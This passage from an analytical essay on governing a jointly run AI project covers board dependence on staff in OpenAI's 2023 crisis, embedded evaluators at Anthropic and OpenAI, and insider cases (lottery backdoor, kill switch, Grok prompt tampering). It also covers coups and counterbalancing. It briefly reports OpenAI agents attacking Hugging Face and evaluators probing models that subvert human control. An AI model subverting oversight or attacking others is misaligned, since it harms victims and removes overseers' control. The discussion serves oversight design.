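The directors failed even though they knew a good deal about the company. One of the four, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist and understood the technology very well. He later testified that he had sent the independent directors a long memo about Altman's conduct. The directors complained that Altman had kept things from them, but by November they had learned enough to act. In the model's terms, the board was informed when it overruled its agent, but it still had to take him back.

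The model doesn't cover threats to resign because nobody in it wants to resign. Aghion and Tirole say a right to quit would matter if the board's choice could badly hurt the staff. In the first example, an informed board gains on average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by overruling the staff's proposal. If the staff would resign in response, and the board would lose more than 0.5 as a result, it should accept the proposal however much it knows. OpenAI's directors stood to lose nearly the whole company to resignations.

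Microsoft made the threat to resign much more believable because it could pay everyone who left and it supplied the computers that OpenAI depended on. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Their letter, which Sutskever himself signed, is therefore not a reliable measure of what they thought of the directors' judgement. Some people presumably signed because everyone else was signing.

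Lack of knowledge still played some part. The directors seem to have badly misjudged how the staff and Microsoft would react, and the staff knew little about the directors' reasons. If the board had published its evidence on the first day, fewer people might have signed the staff letter. But the board's dependence on the staff looks like the bigger cause, since even a much better-informed board would have had nobody to run the company.

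A government has more money and legal power than a nonprofit board, so it could probably survive a longer strike by its engineers. But it would be in a similar position to the board's if those engineers could all move to an AI company within a week. The governments in a joint project could at least bar the project's computer suppliers from hiring its engineers as a group.

### Directors and advisers who understand the system

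One remedy is to appoint directors who can judge the proposals themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts to make up the board of her proposed US project. In the first example, if expertise made the board's study a quarter easier, E would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and the staff would decide only 16% of the time. But directors work part-time, and the system may change every few weeks. A director who worked on it until recently will know it best, but she may have friends among the staff she supervises.

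The board can also hire its own experts. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage. The engineers would report dangerous capabilities to both teams and the board, so that a manager couldn't easily hold back bad news. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 partly so that it wouldn't have to rely on the president's budget staff for its figures. But expert advisers are easy to cut, because nobody can point to the bad decisions they prevented. Congress had also set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, but stopped funding it in 1995.

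Several governments could share one such office. Requiring each to pay a fixed share would solve the free-riding problem, but they would all depend on the same few advisers, who could become powerful in the way Weber expected trained officials to. It would help if each government also employed two or three experts who could check the office's work.

The governments could also ask a competing AI company to review an update. It would have the skill to do so and would gain from finding faults. But it might exaggerate them, and the governments would have to show it a competitor's secrets. They could reduce the exaggeration by paying only for faults that a third party confirms.

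All of these remedies would raise E. They wouldn't protect a board from mass resignation unless the advisers could also run the system.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised something close to a resident adviser. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

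Working inside the company could make a real difference to what an evaluator finds. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and says it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. This is useful evidence, but reviewers who rely on it have to know what to ask for. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop may come across something that nobody thought to mention, or that somebody hoped she wouldn't see.

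Anthropic and OpenAI were slower to agree on what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

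Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, except that Anthropic may redact a few kinds of information, such as customer data. No other evaluator has this much freedom so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit in the lowest one, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

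OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that its models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, decides on any request for further access, and doesn't let Transluce publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

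Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge, and this seems right. The rules about conversations are especially restrictive. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, adds that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that this kind of work has no set standards, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

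Employees may also be afraid to talk. A few weeks after the pledge, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Either way, their former colleagues have a new reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators, which makes the evaluators a weaker channel for urgent warnings from engineers.

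Transluce negotiated what may be the most useful term for a board. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take concerns directly to that committee. Directors will then hear about OpenAI's models from someone who doesn't report to the chief executive, which would have helped the board in 2023. But they will hear only what Transluce can find with the access that OpenAI's managers allow.

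Even with full access, six people can't read much of what a company with thousands of employees produces. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

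The evaluators also can't make anyone act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Governments that hired a contractor could do much better by choosing the evaluators themselves, writing their access into the contract, and refusing to accept a new model until they had read the evaluators' report.

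### Advisers from the same small profession

Few people can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and many of these people know one another. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This precaution protects Anthropic's secrets but doesn't address the social ties.

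Financial dependence is easier to deal with. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it may not need any single company's fees. Other evaluators are less independent. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

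Advisers who are honest and financially independent can still have the same blind spots. Suppose each of three advisers has a 30% chance of missing a hidden flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw is a kind nobody in the profession looks for, and that this 10% is included in each adviser's 30%. All three will then miss it about 11% of the time, and hiring ten more advisers would only bring this down to 10%.

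How much a shared outlook matters depends on what the governments want to know. Most evaluators worry a lot about dangerous AI, so they would probably report a chief executive who was hiding a dangerous model, even if they had friends at the company. They might be less likely to report a few engineers who had secretly built in a mechanism to shut the system down without the governments' approval, because they might think the mechanism was a good idea.

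To find out about that, the governments would need some people from outside the profession, such as hardware security specialists, bank examiners or investigators from their own security services. These people would understand the model less well and take longer to find anything, but they could follow the access records and ask the engineers to explain each exception. They would also be less inclined to accept safety as a sufficient answer.

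## What insiders have done with systems they built or ran

Engineers occasionally have to account for how they used their access, usually after something has gone badly wrong. Three of the five cases below led to criminal convictions in American courts. The evidence for the other two, a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange and unauthorised changes to a chatbot, comes largely from companies' own statements, which are harder to check.

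### San Francisco's locked network

Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, began building a network in 2005 to carry email, databases and internet access for most city departments. At first both he and his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, had the passwords needed to change it, according to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013). By spring 2007 Childs had changed the passwords and refused to give Ybanez the new ones, so only Childs could administer the network. Childs feared that Ybanez would reveal them to management. Ybanez replied that he would if managers asked, since the passwords didn't belong to him.

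His manager, Herbert Tong, found out in May 2007, when a department couldn't reach a state database while Childs was away and Ybanez had no way to fix it. Tong knew this was dangerous, but he was under pressure to finish the network and feared Childs would work less if confronted. He hoped to finish in six to nine months and then move Childs to another project. When Childs was going to be away for a long time, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove he hadn't used them, so he never found out whether they worked.

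In February 2008 Tong told Childs to give Ybanez access, and later asked for the passwords himself. Childs refused both times. On 9 July the department's chief operating officer told him he was being reassigned and asked for the passwords again. Childs claimed he no longer had access, then gave false passwords. Police arrested him three days later. On 21 July he gave the real passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, through his lawyer.

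No department lost service during those 12 days, but nobody could repair or update the network, and the city had to postpone adding two departments. It also put off some electrical work because Childs had set up the network so that a power cut could wipe its settings. Childs held a staff veto, and he had already held a weaker form of it for more than a year because Tong had avoided giving an order that he expected Childs to resist.

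Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. Three experts testified that it was unwise to give out a password at the meeting on 9 July, where other people were listening by speakerphone. But Childs had also lied to his managers, and had filed confidential details of the network with a copyright application that the public could inspect. Prosecutors argued that he wanted to make himself impossible to fire. A jury convicted him, and the court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $1.5 million in restitution.

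The city used a familiar and easy fix: within days of getting the passwords back, it made the network a team project, and several engineers later had full access and a shared backup. Governments that share an AI system could avoid Tong's position by regularly having somebody outside the usual team open the envelope and log in. They would need to start these checks early, because ordering one becomes much harder once they expect a refusal.

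### The lottery association

The closest analogue to a jointly governed AI system is probably a lottery computer. The Multi-State Lottery Association, which belongs to state lotteries (KGLO, *Lottery group settles with winner who sought bigger prize*), built machines that picked their winning numbers. Its security director, Eddie Tipton, wrote the software. CBS News reported that 37 state and territorial lotteries used such software for various games. Each lottery had its own officials, but they relied on one small technical staff for the program. Its results were supposed to be unpredictable, but Tipton hid code in it that let him predict them on a few dates each year. Friends and relatives helped him collect the prizes.

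The lotteries had several safeguards. According to the Iowa Supreme Court's ruling in *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton* (FindLaw), Iowa kept two machines off the internet in a room with a security camera, and officials tossed a coin before each draw to choose between them. Wisconsin had three machines and held regular security audits. A coin toss helps protect against tampering with one machine, but not against hidden code that both machines contain.

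The outside firm that certified the association's software may never have seen the backdoor. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) says that analysts found a difference between a file on Wisconsin's machines and the version the association had submitted for outside verification. Court documents described in NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal* say that somebody installed the unauthorised code after the review. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had described deceiving an auditor who was watching remotely. This is second-hand, and Rhodes was himself a defendant, but on either account nobody made sure that the lotteries were running the program the firm had approved.

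A reproducible build and a routine comparison of hashes would probably have exposed the switch if someone other than Tipton had done the comparing, but that might have been hard to arrange. According to the complaint, he helped deliver the machines to Wisconsin in 2004, helped update their software in late 2007, sometimes had remote access for maintenance, and was present at a few audits. He was also in charge of security, and had spoken at a national conference about the threat that hidden software posed to lotteries. The association had almost no separation of duties where it mattered most, and its owners would naturally have taken any suspicion about the machines to Tipton.

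Colleagues watching Tipton weren't much of a safeguard either. In November 2010, he went into Iowa's draw room to change the clocks on the machines. The faulty security camera recorded only about one second in every minute. Other employees in the room saw nothing unusual, but they testified that they relied on his expertise. They could have noticed him carrying a machine out, but they probably couldn't have told if he was installing the wrong file.

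Testing the results would have been a poor way to find the hidden code. Wisconsin drew its Megabucks numbers twice a week, and the code affected four of the 314 draws from 29 December 2007 to 29 December 2010. An inspector who examined 20 of these draws at random would have had about a 23% chance of including an affected one. Even then, the numbers would have looked as random as any others. The affected draw on 29 December 2007, for example, produced 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49.

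### How the lottery fraud came out

The scheme failed because somebody had to collect the money. In December 2010 a man bought the winning ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot at a convenience store in Des Moines. The first claim came almost a year later, from a Canadian whose description of the purchase didn't match the store's video. A lawyer acting for a trust in Belize then presented the ticket just over an hour before the deadline. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay, and in January 2012 the trust's lawyers withdrew the claim.

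The investigation went slowly. Forgrave, in *The man who cracked the lottery*, describes the file that reached a new prosecutor in 2014 as barely half an inch thick. Investigators had held back the store's video to help them detect false claims. They released part of it on 9 October 2014, and six days later an employee of the Maine lottery told them the buyer was Tipton.

A jury convicted him in 2015 after prosecutors argued that he had installed software that later deleted itself. They couldn't check this because Iowa had already retired its machines and wiped them as part of normal business. Prosecutors learned after the trial that their theory may have been wrong, once an analysis of a Wisconsin machine had uncovered the code (Daily Herald, *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*, 2017).

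Wisconsin had taken its machines out of service in 2013 and kept them in locked storage. When analysts used them to recreate the conditions of the four suspect draws, they got exactly the numbers that had won. If Wisconsin had cleared out its old machines as thoroughly as Iowa did, investigators might never have found out how the fraud worked. Governments sharing an AI system should therefore keep old copies of its software and weights where the operating staff can't reach them. The copies would need protection against theft, since old weights may be nearly as dangerous as new ones.

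In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court threw out the tampering charge because the state had not shown that it investigated diligently enough, and ordered a retrial on the other charge (Justia, *State v. Tipton*, 2017). The ruling made little practical difference because Tipton had already agreed to plead guilty to ongoing criminal conduct (Fox Business, *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*). He received a 25-year sentence, and the association paid $4.3 million to settle a class action (KGLO, *$4.3 million settlement connected to lottery scam case*). The settlement covered nine drawing dates from November 2005 to May 2013 (GGB News, *lottery losers to get paid in class action suit*).

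The head of the Iowa Lottery later said that Iowa officials had "passed this test", as quoted in WHDH's *lottery group settles with winner who sought bigger prize*. That is fair praise for the officials, who refused to pay a suspicious claim, but the safeguards on the machines had failed to reveal the code for years. An engineer with a backdoor into an AI system might never have to submit a claim that someone else could check.

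The comparison may be too pessimistic, because the lotteries had less reason to look for hidden code than governments would have if they thought an AI system might be used against them. A rigged draw mostly hurts the other players, since a lottery expects to pay the jackpot to somebody eventually.

### Sabotage on dismissal at Eaton

Davis Lu had written software for the manufacturer Eaton since 2007. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems, he began to sabotage them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. By August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped people logging in. He had also prepared a hidden program that would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account. The company disabled it on 9 September, and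 the program affected thousands of users around the world.

The Justice Department says the company had placed Lu on leave that day. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio says in *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* that the company had dismissed him. Both give October 2019 as the end of his employment, so leave seems more likely. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. He had cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

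Lu's program was a backdoor, but it had much the same effect as a very broad staff veto. He doesn't seem to have told his managers about it, so it couldn't deter them from removing him. An engineer who wanted to keep his job would do better to let his managers suspect that such a program existed, and he might not even need to write it.

Other Eaton engineers found the malicious code while investigating the crashes. They traced it to a server that only Lu could use, according to PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*. The company had cut his access after the reorganisation but left him this server, where colleagues couldn't see what he was doing. Before governments dismiss an engineer, somebody else should review every program that runs under his name, though in a team of 20 he may well notice the review.

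This case complicates the view that institutions can control experts with the threat of dismissal. The threat may keep most engineers honest, but it also gives those who expect dismissal a reason to prepare. Lu kept his account for more than a year after losing responsibilities.

### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept some of its customers' money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction. On 21 February 2025 the key-holders, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed what looked on their screens like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. Their signatures were genuine, but the transaction gave thieves control of the wallet, and Bybit lost about $1.5 billion.

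Outsiders carried out the theft by compromising the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the signing interface. The FBI blamed North Korea, and no staff disloyalty has come to light. The case shows how much power that developer's position carried, but it isn't evidence of how often developers turn against the people they serve. A disloyal developer would have had an easier job, because he would already have had the access the thieves had to steal.

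According to Safe, the attackers compromised the developer's computer on 4 February, 17 days before the theft. They needed to mislead the signers only once. Bybit soon noticed the theft, and investigators traced it to Safe's interface within a few days. The attackers had removed their changes to the interface within minutes of the theft, but copies survived on the signers' computers and in a public web archive, where the attackers couldn't delete them.

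The signers had separate keys, but they all depended on the same supplier to tell them what they were signing. Their signing devices didn't show the transaction in a form most people could check. If five governments use separate keys but read every request through one display, they have only one check on what the request contains. Each government would need its own signing device and its own software to translate the request into plain language, written by people who don't work for the supplier.

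### Unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. Like other AI companies, it gives its model standing instructions that apply to every conversation. In February 2025 users discovered that these told Grok to ignore sources which said that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anybody, and that the company reversed it once users pointed it out.

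On 14 May Grok's answers to unrelated questions began to refer to the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said somebody had bypassed its review process early that morning and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The company promised to publish the instructions, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

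These incidents involved an AI system, so they are especially relevant, but the evidence is thin. xAI didn't name the person responsible for the May change or publish records of it. Musk himself had often posted about the alleged persecution of white South Africans. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether an employee acted alone, and a company under criticism has an obvious reason to blame an employee. Governments in a joint project would want logs that the company can't edit, so they don't have to take its word for who changed what.

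The promised remedies are sensible. Publishing the instructions lets anybody look for a suspicious sentence, as long as the company publishes all of them and uses the published version. Review would stop a lone employee. But in July an update led Grok to post antisemitic messages and praise Hitler over about 16 hours. xAI blamed outdated instructions this time and didn't claim that an employee had acted without permission. The new monitoring team evidently didn't catch this quickly enough.

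Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok kept bringing up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. They would have taken much longer to notice a change that affected only a few relevant answers. Instructions are also much easier to inspect than a secret loyalty in the model's weights, since they are written in ordinary language.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Power used | How long it lasted | Who found it | What failed |
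|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childs, San Francisco | Staff veto | Over a year of sole control; 12 days of open lockout | His manager, who waited months to act | Shared access and a tested backup |
| Tipton, state lotteries | Backdoor | Affected draws from 2005 to 2013 | Iowa officials doubted a claim, a Maine lottery employee named him, and Wisconsin's analysts found the code | Nobody checked that the machines ran the certified program |
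| Lu, Eaton | Backdoor with the effect of a veto | Sabotage from 2018 to September 2019 | Other engineers investigating crashes | Colleagues couldn't see what he ran on one server |
| Bybit | Framing power, used by outsiders | 17 days of access; one transaction | Bybit, after the money had gone | All the signers relied on one interface |
| Grok | Bypassing approval to change instructions | Unclear in February; hours in May | Users | An employee could change instructions alone or get round review |

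These cases all came to light because people noticed missing money, crashing servers, odd answers or a department that couldn't reach its data, and looked for the cause. Routine inspections uncovered none of them. An insider who used his access rarely and for something less visible would have had a better chance of going unnoticed.

### The limits of detected cases

Some of these insiders were careless. Tipton bought the winning ticket himself, in a store with a camera. Lu included an abbreviation of his name in the name of his hidden program. Childs told a coworker that he had "the keys to the kingdom", although he later said he was joking.

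Careful disloyal insiders are less likely than careless ones to appear in court records. Suppose 50 disloyal insiders are careless and 50 are careful, and investigators catch 80% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. They will catch 40 careless insiders and five careful ones. Anybody who studied only those 45 cases would think that nearly nine in ten disloyal insiders were careless, when only half were.

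The cases also can't be used to estimate how often engineers misuse their access. Many thousands have had similar access and done nothing wrong, and others may have misused it without being discovered. Some employers have probably dismissed the person responsible quietly to avoid publicity. The cases suggest that an engineer in the right position can do a great deal of harm, but not how likely any particular engineer is to do it.

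These insiders' motives also limit the comparison with an AI project. Tipton wanted money, Lu had a grievance, and Childs seems to have been protecting his job as well as his pride. None of them led a faction among the staff, and Tipton's known accomplices were his brother and friends. A faction in an AI project might consist of well-paid engineers who all thought they were preventing a disaster. Higher pay and better treatment would probably do less to discourage them than to discourage someone with a grievance like Lu's.

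Loyal colleagues also limited what several of these people could do. Childs had to shut Ybanez out because Ybanez wouldn't keep the passwords from management. Eaton's other engineers traced Lu's code, and somebody at another lottery recognised Tipton. If those colleagues had belonged to a faction with the insider, they might have kept quiet, and each scheme could have lasted longer. But each extra member might also confess, as Rhodes did after investigators reached him.

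## When military guards have taken power from those they served

Armies provide better evidence about factions than lone programmers do, because removing a ruler usually takes a group. Rulers need guards against invaders and rebels, but guards strong enough to defeat these enemies are also strong enough to remove the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. According to *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), armies deposed more rulers in the last century than all other kinds of political instability combined.

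A general who takes over a government also takes over its enemies. In Mali, for example, soldiers overthrew the president in March 2012 and then had to deal with the same Tuareg rebellion he had faced. McMahon and Slantchev think the usual view of the dilemma overlooks this. On that view, the dilemma gets worse as outside threats grow, since a ruler with dangerous enemies needs a stronger army and a stronger army can more easily overthrow her.

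### A general who inherits the enemy

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler picks a general and decides what resources to give him. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever holds power afterwards must use the army against an outside threat. The army's strength, s, is the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1 and the threat has a strength of T. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), and the general defeats the threat with probability s/(s + T).

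Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his position under the ruler is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He enjoys either position only if he also defeats the threat. His expected payoffs are

Coup: s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

Loyalty: b × s/(s + T)

Suppose s = 4, b = 0.4 and c = 0.2, so a coup has an 80% chance of success. If the threat has strength 1, the general also has an 80% chance of defeating it. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44 to him and loyalty is worth 0.32, so he attempts the coup. If the threat has strength 12, he has only a 25% chance of defeating it. A coup is then worth nothing and loyalty is worth 0.1, so he stays loyal.

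With these numbers, the ruler can safely give the army a strength of about 2.2 against the small threat and about 8.2 against the large one. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup, though she may have to keep the army weaker than she would like.

McMahon and Slantchev therefore blame coups on uncertainty. Generals specialise in assessing threats, so they often know more about them than the ruler does. If she expects the large threat, gives the army a strength of 8 and turns out to face the small one, the general will attempt a coup. If she expects the small threat and gives the army a strength of 2, he will stay loyal, but if the threat is large he will have only about a 14% chance of defeating it, compared with 40% at a strength of 8.

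The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. McMahon and Slantchev cite studies which found that coups are less likely during wars and crises, when rulers and generals can both see the threat clearly. But soldiers at war may also have fewer opportunities to plot. McMahon and Slantchev's own data come from Iraq, where Saddam Hussein kept or promoted at least 19 of 27 senior commanders after the Iran-Iraq War. This supports their separate claim that rulers want competent generals and prefer to control them by limiting their resources, but it is little evidence of what causes coups.

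Engineers usually know more than governments about what an AI system can do, so a joint project would have the kind of information gap that leads guards to seize power in the model. An outside threat might keep the engineers loyal, depending on what they wanted. A faction that hoped to run the system for years would have to face the governments' enemies, and probably the governments too, while one that wanted only to block one deployment or use the system once would face much less of this opposition.

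### The Praetorian Guard in 193

The Praetorian Guard protected Roman emperors and was by far the strongest force in the city. The frontier armies were much larger, but they were weeks away. Pertinax became emperor at the start of 193 and tried to restore discipline in the guard. On 28 March about 200 guardsmen marched into the palace. Cassius Dio, a historian who was then a senator in Rome, thought Pertinax had enough loyal troops nearby to stop them, but Pertinax went out to reason with them and they killed him.

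Two men then bid for the guard's support. Sulpicianus, the dead emperor's father-in-law, made his offers inside the guard's camp, while a rich senator named Didius Julianus shouted his from outside the wall. By Dio's account, Julianus won by raising the price from 20,000 to 25,000 sesterces a soldier. Dio disliked Julianus and may have exaggerated the scene. The Senate, which had the formal authority to recognise an emperor, recognised Julianus that evening with armed guardsmen all around.

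The guard could sell the succession because nobody could rule in Rome without its protection. The urban cohorts were the nearest thing Rome had to a rival force, but they lived in the same camp as the guard, and their commander, the city prefect Sulpicianus, was one of the two bidders.

Septimius Severus, who commanded an army on the Danube, marched on Rome, and Julianus died in early June after 66 days in power. Severus ordered the guardsmen to parade without their weapons, surrounded them with his own soldiers, dismissed them all and replaced them with men from his legions. In 222 the new guard also murdered an emperor, so replacing the guardsmen had not removed the power that came with their position.

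McMahon and Slantchev's model fits part of this story. The guardsmen did inherit a dangerous enemy when they chose an emperor, but this enemy didn't deter them, apparently because they underestimated it. The model assumes that soldiers know how large the threat is. An overconfident faction of engineers might make the same mistake as the guardsmen and do a great deal of damage before realizing it.

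### The Mamluks in 1250

Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, tried to avoid disloyalty by recruiting soldiers who had no families or land in the country and owed their positions to him. He bought Turkic boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea and had them trained as elite slave soldiers, or Mamluks. But the boys grew up together, shared a language and lived in the same barracks on an island in the Nile, and they became strongly loyal to one another.

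He died in November 1249, while a French crusade was invading Egypt. His son Turanshah arrived to succeed him in February 1250. In early April the Egyptian army, in which the Mamluks played a leading part, defeated the crusaders and captured their king. Turanshah gave important offices to followers he had brought with him and threatened his father's Mamluks. They killed him on 2 May. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, and they kept up their numbers mainly by buying more boys from abroad.

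The timing fits the model well. The crusaders were no longer much of a threat, and the Mamluks expected to do worse under the new sultan, so T and b had both fallen. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that a ruler may be in grave danger when a threat suddenly ends, because the army still has the strength she gave it. However, Turanshah's threats might have gotten him killed even if the war had continued.

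The Mamluks had been loyal to al-Salih personally, and his son could not inherit that loyalty. Governments that take over the staff of an existing AI company could have a similar problem if the engineers are loyal to the company's founder. Hiring engineers with no ties to any of the governments might not help much, since they could become loyal mainly to each other.

### Setting armed forces against each other

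Many rulers have tried to protect themselves by dividing armed power between competing organisations, a strategy political scientists call counterbalancing. A ruler might create a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia alongside the army. The political scientist Erica De Bruin explained in an interview with Hamilton College that these forces report to the government separately from the army and have access to the places plotters would need to seize.

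*Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) introduces De Bruin's dataset, which covers 1960 to 2010. She compiled it from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources on 110 countries, according to *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), a summary of her book on the subject. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but that such rulers don't face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

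De Bruin compared 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found that rival forces' willingness to resist mattered more than whether they made it harder for plotters to coordinate. A presidential guard has good reason to fight a coup by the army because the new rulers may disband the guard.

The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the kind of force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that new militias and intelligence services raised that risk in the next year, while De Bruin found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Her case studies partly fit this pattern. New police forces worked well in Sierra Leone and Cuba, and a militia worked badly in Mali. But Ghana's ruler built up a presidential guard and lost power to a coup in 1966.

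It isn't clear that the new forces cause the extra coup attempts. Officers may resent a new rival and attempt a coup before it grows strong, but rulers may also create a new force because they already expect a coup. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out the second explanation with her data. Gutmann, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, says his own work also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing for preventing coups. He would like to know whether her finding about coup success holds under other measures of counterbalancing.

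Rival armed forces also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. In the Dominican Republic, a 1963 coup was bloodless, but a 1965 attempt led to war. A ruler who maintains rival forces may therefore be harder to overthrow, but an attempt may do the country more harm.

### Guards and engineers

The Praetorians' most important advantage was exclusive access, and a small operating staff could easily have it too. If only one team can load a model or repair the approval check, the governments have to deal with that team, much as anyone who wanted to be emperor had to deal with the guard. Engineers could also develop a shared identity like the Mamluks', especially if they work behind strict security and can't discuss their jobs with outsiders.

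Soldiers can betray a ruler simply by not defending him. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the old regime. Skilled engineers are in much the same position, because anyone who seized an AI project would still need them. They might stand aside during a coup even if they would never have started one.

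But engineers have no weapons. If a team openly refuses to give up control, the governments can send police to the data centre, as San Francisco did with Terry Childs. Even then, the governments might not control the machines, because they may not know the passwords or how to undo the team's changes. They might also be unable to restart the system safely.

A coup also depends heavily on what other people expect. Its leaders have to look like winners from the start, and a plot can collapse within hours if a few units stay loyal. Plotters usually have to approach other officers beforehand, any of whom might report them. A hidden backdoor works whatever people expect, and one engineer may be able to build and use it without approaching anyone. The number of past coups is therefore a poor guide to how often engineers would use a backdoor. It is probably a better guide to how often staff would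 revolt openly, since colleagues would then have to decide whom to follow.

### Two teams that can each halt the system

Two rival engineering teams, the nearest equivalent to the printers' two parties, would also counterbalance each other if each could halt the AI system on its own. Suppose each team independently has a 10% chance of coming under a faction's control. If the model starts causing harm and the governments have only one team, there is a 10% chance that a faction controls that team and refuses to halt the model. With two teams, the chance that factions control both is 1%.

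A second team makes it much less likely that nobody will stop a dangerous model. But any faction that controls a team can also halt a useful model to extract concessions, and adding the second team raises the chance that a faction controls at least one from 10% to 19%.

Even loyal teams can cause long stoppages. Suppose each team halts the system by mistake in 2% of weeks and, on any given day after a halt, has an even chance of judging a restart safe. A single team would cause about one halt a year, lasting two days on average. Two teams would cause about two halts a year. If both had to agree to a restart on the same day, and judged independently, each halt would last four days on average, so the system would be down for about eight days a year instead of two.

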